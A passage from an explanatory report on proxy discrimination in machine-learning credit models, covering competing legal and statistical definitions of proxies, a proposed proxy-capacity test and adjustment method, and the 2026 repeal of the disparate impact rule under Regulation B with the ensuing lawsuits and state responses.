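Few credit features meet this condition. In the earlier worked example, group membership accounted for 2.4 of the 4.4 points that the blind model added for a short credit history, but the other 2 points are enough to keep the feature from being a proxy. A credit score is not a proxy either, because people who have missed payments tend to default more often than others of the same race. ZIP code would be a proxy only if local layoffs, house prices and everything else about a place did not help the lender predict default once it knew the applicant's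 race.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) uses a broader definition, in which a feature is a proxy if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the attribute. This includes the short credit history but excludes coincidental correlations. For example, a life insurer's model might charge more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which predict certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer knew the applicants' genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people charged more are Black, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that controlled for race.

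Anyone with outcome data can check for this kind of proxy by adding the attribute to the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) did this for the credit-based scores that car insurers use, controlling for race, ethnicity and income. It treated whether there was a proxy effect and how large it was as separate questions. A drawback of this check is that the result can depend on which outcome the model predicts. A ZIP code might be a proxy for race in a model of default but not in a model of fraud.

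Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, measure a feature's link to the attribute without reference to the outcome. Drawing on Tschantz, they define a feature's proxy capacity as the extent to which someone could recreate the attribute from it. Capacity differs from proxy use, which means the feature affects the model's predictions. Photographs reveal skin color, for example, but not every system that processes faces uses that information against anyone.

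A court has to give a yes-or-no answer even though a variable's capacity to act as a proxy is a matter of degree. In EU law, a decision based on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected trait is direct discrimination, which a business generally cannot justify. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic link, not just a statistical one. For example, where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit model that rewards marriage directly discriminates by sexual orientation. In a 2017 case involving the finance company Jyske Finans, the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth is not tied to ethnic origin in this way, because a country can have more than one ethnic group. ZIP code, credit history and credit scores would probably all fail this test too. A court would then treat their use as possible indirect discrimination, which a lender may justify.

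Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine capacity with use. They break a model into its intermediate calculations, such as one branch of a decision tree, and look for a calculation that is both strongly associated with the attribute and influential in the decision. They measure the association between a calculation X and an attribute Z as

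1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if each of the two predicts the other. Suppose a city has four equally large ZIP codes, two entirely white and two entirely Black. ZIP code as a whole scores 0.5, because it reveals race but race does not reveal the ZIP code. A rule that separates the two white ZIP codes from the two Black ones scores 1. A rule that puts one white and one Black ZIP code on each side scores 0, so a model could use it without using race.

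Influence is the chance that a decision would change if one applicant's result in the calculation were replaced with that of another applicant picked at random. If a bank approved everyone from the white ZIP codes and nobody else, that rule's influence would be 0.5.

This definition can expose a lender that hides its use of a proxy for race. A bank might approve people from white ZIP codes and people elsewhere who showed little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approvals could then show no association with race, yet an auditor able to read the model would find the branch that sorts applicants by race. But the method depends on how the model is written, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a determined lender could evade it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extended the method to linear regression.

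The definitions disagree about three of the most common features in lending:

| Definition | ZIP code, for race | Length of credit history, for age | Credit score, for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates with the attribute | Yes, where neighborhoods are segregated | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts default only through the attribute | Rarely, since places differ in other ways | No, if a longer record predicts repayment among people of the same age | No, since past payments predict default within each group |
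| Can recreate the attribute | Almost fully in some places, hardly at all in others | Well for very long histories, less well for short ones | Weakly, because the groups' scores overlap |
| Is associated with the attribute and influences the decision | Depends on which ZIP codes the model groups together | Depends on where the model splits it | Influence is large, association modest |

### Why a model finds new proxies

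A regulator could ban the best-known proxies along with the attribute. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this works against people who want to hide discrimination behind a proxy, such as the banks that once refused to serve Black neighborhoods, but not against a trained model. Training keeps any feature that helps predict the outcome, regardless of why it does. If the lender removes the features that stand in for a banned attribute, training shifts their weight to the next best substitutes.

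Their main example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars US health insurers and employers from using genetic test results as well as family medical history and visits to a genetic counselor. A model denied this information could still use membership in an online genetics community, or a combination of location, browsing and shopping data. For race, it might use the shows a person streams or the hair products they buy. A reviewer might not recognize such combinations as proxies even after seeing them.

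Prince and Schwarcz call this result "virtually inevitable", but only where no permitted data captures the attribute's predictive power more directly. Where such data exists, collecting it can make proxies less useful. If one group defaults more often only because its members have less stable jobs, a lender that has employment records gains nothing from guessing who belongs to the group.

Prince and Schwarcz's article makes an argument but reports no measurements. Neither the loan audit by Coots and colleagues nor the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues found a model that fully reconstructed race, but both used fairly conventional credit data. A lender that added location and browsing records might come much closer to the full reconstruction Prince and Schwarcz describe.

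### Sharma's test for proxy capacity

A lender with hundreds of variables needs a rule for deciding which to investigate. Many lenders now sort them into red, yellow and green lists, partly by judgment. In November 2026, Sharma, who works at the online lending company Upstart, proposed a numerical test that would make the sorting more consistent. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

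The lender divides a feature's values into regions and finds, for each region, the share of applicants who belong to a protected group. It then takes the highest of these shares and compares it with a threshold T. The feature counts as a proxy if

max over regions R of P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T

where X is the feature and Z = 1 marks membership of the group. For a feature with categories, such as ZIP code, each category is a region. For a numerical feature, the lender can use equal-sized bins, such as ten bins with a tenth of the applicants in each. The size of the bins matters. A single bin containing everyone only gives the group's overall share, while bins of one applicant each always produce a maximum of 100 percent.

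A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes differently, so Sharma fixes the strength of the evidence instead. By Bayes' rule,

odds of membership in the region = B × odds of membership overall

The number B, called the Bayes factor, is how many times more common the region is among members of the group than among everyone else. If π is the group's overall share of applicants, solving for the share in the region gives the threshold:

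T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, T is 3.8/4.6, or 0.826, for a group that makes up 20 percent of applicants, and 0.57/1.54, or 0.37, for a group that makes up 3 percent. A fixed cutoff of 95 percent would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants and about 614 for the 3 percent group, so proxies for small minorities would almost never meet the cutoff.

Taking a maximum also lets chance inflate the result, especially in small regions, so Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate of each share. A lender that has to guess race must make a further correction, because errors in the guesses usually make a revealing region look less revealing. If the guesses average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else, a region that is really 95 percent members will appear to be 86 percent, and the lender should lower T accordingly. The correction fails if the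 guesses draw on the feature under test, which is a problem for ZIP code because lenders commonly estimate race from surname and address.

Suppose 12 percent of a lender's applicants are Black and the lender sets B at 19, which makes T about 0.72. ZIP code would count as a proxy if three-quarters of the applicants from any sizable ZIP code were Black. A credit score would probably pass, because even the lowest band of scores is unlikely to be 72 percent Black. If B were 3, T would fall to 0.29, and the Black share of the lowest band might well exceed that. Length of credit history would probably count as a proxy for being 62 or older at either value of B, since almost everyone with a record of more than 45 years is that old.

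### Why averages miss local proxies

Most screening tools measure how closely a feature and an attribute are related on average. Sharma compared five of these measures with the new test on simulated samples of 10,000 records, with a group that makes up 20 percent of the population. In the "smooth ramp", membership becomes steadily more common as the feature rises. In the "local pocket", it is very common in one tenth of the records, just below the middle of the range, and uncommon everywhere else. In the "rare" case, a yes-or-no feature is true for only 1 percent of people, nearly all of them members. At the highest strength of association, the results included:

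| Simulated feature | Sharma's statistic | Correlation | AUC for ranking members above others | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.315 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.147 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.014 |

Correlation misses the local pocket because the pocket lies near the middle of the feature's range, so members and non-members of the group have almost the same average value. A reviewer who saw a correlation of 0.02 would probably approve the feature. But the pocket contains nearly half of the group's members, and a decision tree can isolate it with only two splits.

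The same problem can occur in real data. Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies in 48,842 US census records from 1994 using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. When Sharma reanalyzed these records, coming from the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than coming from China, India or Vietnam did. The United States scored high because almost 44,000 people in the records come from there, although only 1 percent of them belong to the group. The new test flagged China, India and Vietnam instead of the United States. Between 82 and 98 percent of the people from these three countries belong to the group.

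The test can overstate the importance of a revealing value that an average would obscure. One such value is enough to mark a feature as a proxy, even if few applicants have it and the model doesn't use it. In Weerts and colleagues' terms, the test measures a feature's capacity to act as a proxy but not whether the model uses it as one.

### Ways to reduce what a feature reveals

The usual response to a proxy is to drop it, which also discards any information it carries about repayment. A lender can sometimes keep part of that information by trimming the feature. If length of credit history reveals who is over 62, the lender could record every history longer than 25 years as 25. The top value would then include people in their forties as well as retirees, and the data would still distinguish a 2-year record from a 20-year one. Trimming works only when the revealing values lie at the ends of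 the range, not in the middle.

Adding random noise to the feature blurs revealing values wherever they lie. Unfortunately, it blurs the information about repayment just as much.

Adversarial debiasing, which Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell described in 2018, changes how the whole model learns. The lender trains two models together. One predicts default, and the other, the adversary, guesses each applicant's group from that prediction. The adversary learns to guess as well as it can, while training adjusts the default model to minimize

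error in predicting default − λ × adversary's error in guessing the group

The number λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to hide the group. The lender needs data on group membership during training but not when it scores applicants. How much the method removes depends on the adversary, because a simple one that detects only straight-line relationships would miss a pattern like the local pocket. Weerts and colleagues point out that if an outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model of the outcome will reproduce the association. So if groups default at different rates, hiding the group completely must reduce accuracy, whatever the adversary.

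### Sharma's learned adjustment

Sharma proposes correcting the suspect feature before it reaches the lending model:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

Here g is a model that calculates a correction for each applicant from features that are not themselves proxies. Training chooses g to minimize

(highest group share in any region)² + λ × average squared correction

A large λ keeps corrections small, which preserves the feature but removes less of its proxy capacity. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but applicants jump from one bin to the next and the maximum from one region to another. Sharma therefore counts each applicant partly toward several neighboring bins and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. As in adversarial debiasing, the lender uses data on group membership only in training.

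In the simulated tests, Sharma varied how strongly a feature revealed the group. Three versions exceeded the threshold of 0.826, with scores of 0.83, 0.89 and 0.95. After adjustment, all three scored 0.45 or less when g was a neural network and 0.28 or less when it was a set of boosted trees. When the feature strongly predicted the outcome, including it unadjusted raised the main model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. The adjusted feature kept 68 to 88 percent of that gain with the neural network and 79 to 90 percent with the trees. When the feature weakly predicted the outcome, the original gain was only about 0.01 or less, and the share kept ranged from 39 to 137 percent, which is too erratic to mean much given only three runs of each test.

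For a test on real data, Sharma used Folktables, a collection of US census survey records, to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 in 2018. Sharma checked whether education, recorded on a 24-level scale, was a proxy for being listed as "some other race alone", a group that made up 11.7 percent of the records. Among people without a high school diploma, the cautious estimate of the group's share was 29 percent, just over the 28 percent threshold for B = 3, so education counted as a proxy. It would not have counted at B = 19, the value Sharma used in the simulations, because the threshold would have been about 72 percent.

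| Version of the education feature | Highest group share (cautious estimate) | Gain in AUC over removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Moderate noise | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Strong noise | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Adjusted by neural network, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted by neural network, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted by neural network, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 |

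At λ = 0.05, the adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of the gain while the group's highest share fell close to its overall share. Noise removed nearly all of the gain before it had lowered the highest share half as much. These results favor the adjustment over noise, but the gain is small, since removing education altogether lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. The paper has no results on loans, so it is unknown how much a lender would save by adjusting features rather than dropping them.

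### Features that reveal an attribute only together

Weerts and colleagues distinguish a simple proxy, a single feature, from a complex proxy, a set of features that reveals the attribute when a model uses them together. One of their examples is a school that used to admit only boys. Suppose 30 percent of its graduates left before girls could attend and half of the rest are men, so that 65 percent of all its graduates are men. If half of a lender's applicants are men, T is 95 percent at B = 19, so the school passes Sharma's test. Year of graduation also passes, since it reveals almost nothing about sex by itself. But every applicant who graduated from this school before the change is a man, and a decision tree can find these applicants with two splits.

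The adjuster doesn't solve this problem. The lending model receives the adjusted feature along with the other features from which g calculated the correction. If an applicant's original value was 12 and the correction was −3, the model receives 9 and the features needed to calculate the −3. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore learn the correction and undo it. The adjusted feature reveals less about the group by itself, but the full set of features contains exactly as much information about the group as before. This may be one reason why the adjusted feature remains so useful for prediction, but Sharma's experiments cannot show whether it is, because they do not measure how well the full set predicts group membership before and after the adjustment.

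Testing every combination of features is impractical. A lender with 500 features has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. Even if it tested only the pairs, a false alarm rate of 5 percent would lead it to flag over 6,000 by chance. The method of Datta and colleagues can find some combinations, but it misses cases where many weak proxies in different parts of a model add up to a strong one.

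In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the combined strength of the proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and taking its AUC. They weaken the proxies by removing the strongest predictors of the attribute one at a time. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the second model should be the same type as the lender's, so that it can detect the same patterns.

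Such a measurement is useful for comparing data sets, but it is hard to base a ban on it. As Datta and colleagues note, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from a large enough set of features, so a rule against sets that predict one would prohibit most machine learning models. Sharma leaves complex proxies to tests of disparate impact. Those tests offer less protection for credit cards and car loans now that Regulation B no longer has a disparate impact rule.

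### Who decides which proxies are acceptable

A lender cannot determine which features it may keep from a measure of proxy capacity alone. The industry accepts credit scores even though they clearly differ between groups, and Sharma suggests using such accepted features as reference points when choosing the threshold B. A lender that did so would be fitting its threshold to existing practice, so credit scores would pass by design. Any feature that revealed as much about group membership would also pass, even if it predicted repayment much less well.

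In Datta and colleagues' method, software lists the proxies it finds and a person then judges each one. In one test they trained a decision tree on the records of 125 credit applicants in Japan, after removing gender. The tree's decisions had almost no association with gender, at 0.005 on their scale, but its first split, on whether the applicant was jobless, scored 0.020. They note that a lender could defend using joblessness as a business necessity. The scores do not measure whether a split has a plausible connection to repayment.

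Such judgments also change. In 2017, Datta and colleagues gave hairstyle as an example of a trait that US law did not treat as a proxy for race, however strong the correlation, because people choose it. Prince and Schwarcz report that New York and California changed their laws in 2019 so that race includes hair texture and hairstyles historically associated with it.

The closest precedent for length of credit history may be *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), an employment case that Prince and Schwarcz discuss. A company had fired a worker shortly before he became entitled to his pension. The US Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. It added that the case would be different if the employer had used pension status to target older workers. By the same reasoning, a lender could use a long credit history as evidence of experience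 with debt but not to identify older applicants. A trained model has neither purpose, so a court would have to look at why the lender included the feature.

Fagan would avoid the question of purpose by comparing models. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one of them uses ZIP code, the lender should use the other. More generally, the lender should choose the model with the weakest total proxy power, a standard that covers combinations of features as well as single ones. Models that differ in accuracy are harder to compare, and for these Fagan suggests lawmakers set caps on proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more about particular variables. Fagan would leave it to plaintiffs to find the less discriminatory model, provided they have access to data for testing.

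## Judging a model by its effects, and the 2026 repeal of that test

Enforcing a rule about inputs or proxies requires examining the model or its data. The effects test, also called the disparate impact rule, starts instead with a count of who got loans. Regulation B recognized the test from 1977 until July 21, 2026, when the CFPB's repeal took effect. The test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, but for most other consumer loans, whether it applies now depends on state law and on how courts read ECOA.

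### The steps of a disparate impact claim

The test began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held that the requirements were illegal even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

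A credit claim follows the same steps. Suppose a lender accepts only applicants who have held the same job for two years. A plaintiff must first show that this requirement causes a disparity, such as disqualifying many more women than men. The lender must then justify it, perhaps with records showing that people who changed jobs recently default more often. Even if the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a practice that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. One might be to count years in the same occupation rather than with the same employer.

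Under the official comment on the old Regulation B, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve "as well by means that are less disparate in their impact". The comment's example was a minimum income for an overdraft line, which might exclude more women than men. The lender could probably keep the minimum if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. The test therefore allowed even a large disparity in approval rates if the lender had good evidence for the practice and no less disparate alternative that worked as well.

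A trained model complicates the first step, because the plaintiff has to identify the practice that causes the disparity. An analyst can test a job tenure rule by dropping it and recounting the approvals. But if the analyst drops one feature from a model and retrains the model, other features take up much of the dropped feature's weight, and the gap between groups may hardly change. A plaintiff who tested 200 features one at a time might conclude that none of them causes the disparity, even though together they produce it. Employment law lets a plaintiff challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A plaintiff in a credit case would need a court to treat a model the same way.

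### Measuring a disparity

Analysts commonly measure a disparity in approvals with the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

AIR = protected group's approval rate / comparison group's approval rate

If a lender approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the AIR is 45/60, or 0.75.

Many analysts compare the result with 0.80, a benchmark known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from hiring guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Neither ECOA nor Regulation B adopts this benchmark, and nothing about lending makes 0.80 a natural dividing line.

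The AIR does not account for sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, the rates above mean 9 approvals compared with 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 in each group, they mean 900 compared with 1,200, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

The AIR also depends on where the lender sets its cutoff. To compare the scores themselves, analysts use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

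SMD = (protected group's average score − comparison group's average score) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose the protected group averages 640 and the comparison group 670, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. The SMD is −30/60, or −0.5, whatever the cutoff. The approval rates vary a great deal:

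| Cutoff | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | AIR | Protected group's denial rate divided by the comparison group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| 670 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| 730 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 1.1 |

The same model passes the four-fifths benchmark with a low cutoff and fails it badly with a high one. An analyst who compared denials instead of approvals would reach the opposite conclusion about which cutoff is worse. The SMD avoids this problem and also works for interest rates, but it can miss a gap that occurs only near the cutoff, where the lender's decisions change.

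### What a disparity can and cannot reveal

An AIR of 0.75 does not show that a model has misused anything. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, for an AIR of 1. It then advertises in a Black neighborhood, attracts another 100 Black applicants with weaker finances, and approves 30 of them using the same model. The lender has now approved 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45 percent, so its AIR has fallen to 0.75 even though 30 more people have loans.

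A good AIR can also hide misuse. Datta and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that balanced its approvals by accepting people who would probably turn down a loan.

The AIR also doesn't measure whether a model estimates risk correctly, which Coots and colleagues try to detect with a profit test. At the platform they audited, a more accurate model would have lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers by 3 points, and the AIR would have fallen as well.

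Even so, the effects test can catch disparities that an input ban misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the blind model approved 100 of 400 group members and 400 of 600 others, for an AIR of 0.375. The model that scored everyone at the average of the attribute approved all 1,000, for an AIR of 1. Neither model scored applicants using their own group membership, so a ban on that input does not distinguish between them. Under the effects test, a plaintiff could demand a justification for the blind model and propose the averaging model as an alternative. The lender would reply that the alternative serves its purpose less well because it cuts expected profit from $114,000 to $96,000. A court might agree, but the lender would still have had to defend its choice.

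The test also covers decisions other than which features to use, such as the choice of default label, the cutoff or a minimum loan size. It covers combinations of features too, including complex proxies, without requiring anyone to name them in advance.

### The CFPB's reading of the statute

The CFPB proposed to repeal the test in November 2025, after an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published the rule as proposed. It adds a sentence to Regulation B stating that the effects test does not apply under ECOA.

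In the published rule, the CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" based on the listed characteristics. Some other civil rights statutes contain words about results. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race, and a landlord can make homes unavailable to a group without meaning to. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under that act in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it called this kind of language centrally important.

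The law against age discrimination in employment contains a similar contrast. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a plurality of the Court found an effects test in the section on practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, but not in the neighboring section, a plain ban on discrimination. Three other justices found no effects test anywhere in the law, so they agreed about the plain ban. The CFPB concludes that ECOA resembles the plain ban.

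The Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending is harder to fit into this argument. Like ECOA, it forbids lenders to discriminate and does not mention results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers by pointing to an exemption in that section that lets appraisers consider factors other than race and other protected attributes, which they would not need if the section banned only deliberate discrimination. By contrast, ECOA's exceptions, such as the one for scoring age, permit conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, so they do not imply that the act covers effects.

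This distinction is reasonable but not decisive. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after enacting the section. It also acknowledges that the Court explained its holding on the section only briefly, which means a judge could still apply that holding to ECOA.

### The evidence for an effects test in ECOA

Supporters of the test rely heavily on the act's history. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee told courts and agencies that they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. A House report also supported looking at effects. Some commenters who supported the repeal objected that the key words of the ban date from 1974, before either report. But the reports accompanied the bill that reenacted the whole act.

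The drafting history from 1974 also provides some evidence. A draft of the original bill defined discrimination as making an "invidious distinction". A witness warned Congress that this wording might require proof of intent, which *Griggs* did not, and the subcommittee removed the definition. In 1995 and 1997, Congress declined to pass bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that Congress's failure to change a statute is weak evidence of what the statute means.

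The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, adds that federal agencies held a consistent view for decades. According to its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the Justice Department and several lending and housing regulators jointly recognized disparate impact claims under ECOA in 1994.

Supporters also make weaker arguments from ECOA's wording. The statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Court used in *Griggs*, but the Court also used "because of" there, with no apparent difference in meaning. ECOA also requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this clause may only separate degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness.

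Court decisions partly support each side. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA in a 1982 case about a widow whose card American Express canceled after her husband died. The Fifth Circuit did the same in 1987, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. The Sixth and D.C. Circuits assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible. The CFPB objects that the Ninth and Fifth Circuits did not analyze the statute's wording, and it notes that the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the statute has no language about effects. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, states that no circuit has decisively upheld the claims, which is true only if a holding with little reasoning does not count.

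The CFPB probably has the better argument from ECOA's wording alone, and the Supreme Court now gives wording priority over committee reports. The other side's best precedent is the 2015 holding on mortgage lending, in which the Court found an effects test in very similar language.

Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Private plaintiffs can therefore still bring disparate impact claims under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the new rule. But ECOA protects a lender from liability if it follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid.

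### Proxies after the repeal

The CFPB kept a ban on proxies, which matters more now that the effects test is gone. The revised comment on Regulation B permits neutral criteria unless they function as proxies that someone "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Many commenters had warned that discrimination by automated models would be hard to prove without an effects test. The CFPB replied that neutral policies can still violate the law if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination.

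Because this ban requires intent, it is narrower than most definitions of a proxy that researchers have proposed. Using a ZIP code that reveals race almost perfectly would not violate it unless the lender meant to favor or harm a group by doing so. Most complex proxies would also fall outside the ban, because nobody designs the combinations of features that a boosted-tree model finds.

The case is harder when a lender discovers a proxy in its model and keeps it because it predicts default. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply this standard to the new comment, knowledge of a proxy alone will not make a lender liable, and the ban will affect few trained models. If they apply a looser standard, a lender's own test results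 could become evidence against it, giving it a reason not to test.

The CFPB declined to say whether statistics alone can prove disparate treatment, because it considered courts better placed to decide. It also declined to state that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results. According to another law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the rule nevertheless signals that they may.

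### Whether the test makes lenders consider race

The most serious objection to the effects test is that it may lead lenders to choose policies for their racial results, although the law requires them to ignore race. A lender that fears liability has to compare approval rates by race and consider changing any policy that produces a gap. The CFPB quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a 2009 employment case that disparate impact rules put "a racial thumb on the scales". The agency argues that this pressure can lead lenders to treat similar people differently by race, which the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids the government to do or require.

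Suppose a lender has two models with the same AUC and picks the one that approves more Black applicants. A white applicant whom only the other model would have approved could argue that he was denied the loan because of his race. Defenders of the test told the CFPB that credit differs from college admissions because applicants do not compete for a fixed number of places. That answers only part of the objection, because changing models usually still moves some applicants below the cutoff.

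A better defense is that the chosen model scores every applicant by the same formula, which does not use race. Setting a lower cutoff for one group would be disparate treatment, and the effects test has never required it. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that careless use of disparate impact could push defendants toward numerical quotas. It kept the test but required plaintiffs to show that a specific policy caused the disparity.

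The dispute is also about how lenders behave in practice, and there is little evidence on that. Opponents of the repeal pointed out that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing their approvals by race. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) gives several examples in which an analysis of effects led lenders to adopt fairer and more inclusive practices. These few examples come from an advocacy group and cannot show how lenders behave in general. An anonymous commenter on the other side argued that there is no clear empirical evidence that disparate impact liability improves access to credit.

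Lenders also complain that they cannot always predict how a new policy will affect each group, so they may avoid policies that would expand credit overall. Some said that examiners measured disparities inconsistently. The CFPB added that liability for effects may burden developers of AI models that could reach more borrowers. A lender that introduces a new model does face uncertainty, although testing the model on past applications first would reduce it.

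The same CFPB rule restricted special purpose credit programs, which could openly take race into account. ECOA allows for-profit lenders to run these programs for people who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms. Regulation B used to let the programs select participants by race or sex, but for-profit lenders may no longer select them by race, color, national origin or sex.

### Lawsuits, housing law and the states

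Two lawsuits ask federal courts to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. NFHA (2026) argues that the CFPB's reading contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, two of the plaintiffs are companies that sell statistical analysis, software and other help with fair lending compliance, so they have a commercial interest in the test. The plaintiffs also contend that the CFPB analyzed the rule's costs inadequately and that its acting director had no authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

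The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. They challenge the repeal of the effects test, the limits on special purpose programs, and the narrowing of the rule against discouraging people from applying. NCLC's announcement of the suit, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. That evidence is stronger than a raw gap in approvals, but it concerns mortgages, the one large market where federal law still has an effects test.

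That protection comes from the Fair Housing Act, so it does not depend on Regulation B. The act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one, including home equity lines of credit. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation under the act. A repeal would remove HUD's instructions on how to prove and defend against disparate impact claims, but it could not abolish the claims, because the Supreme Court has held that the act itself allows them.

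On August 7, 2026, the FTC, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Outside housing, borrowers now have to rely mainly on state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, but only some of these statutes allow disparate impact claims. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key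 Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender may therefore have to keep testing its card and car loan models for disparities even if the CFPB wins both lawsuits.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A court that fully accepted this argument would cast doubt on other effects tests too, since they all give lenders a reason to look at racial results. But under the usual three-step test, a lender can also avoid liability by justifying its practice and showing that no alternative works as well, so the association's argument is strongest where the law makes that defense too difficult to use.

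## Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities

A lender defending its model against an effects claim needs to know whether another model would predict default about as well with a smaller disparity. Someone had to think up each alternative to a hand-built scorecard, but with machine learning a lender can train thousands of alternatives at little expense. Many will be almost equally accurate while approving different people, which researchers call "model multiplicity."

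### Why equally accurate models disagree

Training depends on some arbitrary choices, such as which past loans go into the training sample and which random numbers start the process. Suppose different choices produce two models that each misjudge 100 of 1,000 past borrowers. One wrongly predicts default for 40 Black borrowers who repaid, and the other does so for 20. Both are 90 percent accurate, and the training objective favors neither, because it counts errors the same way whichever borrowers they affect.

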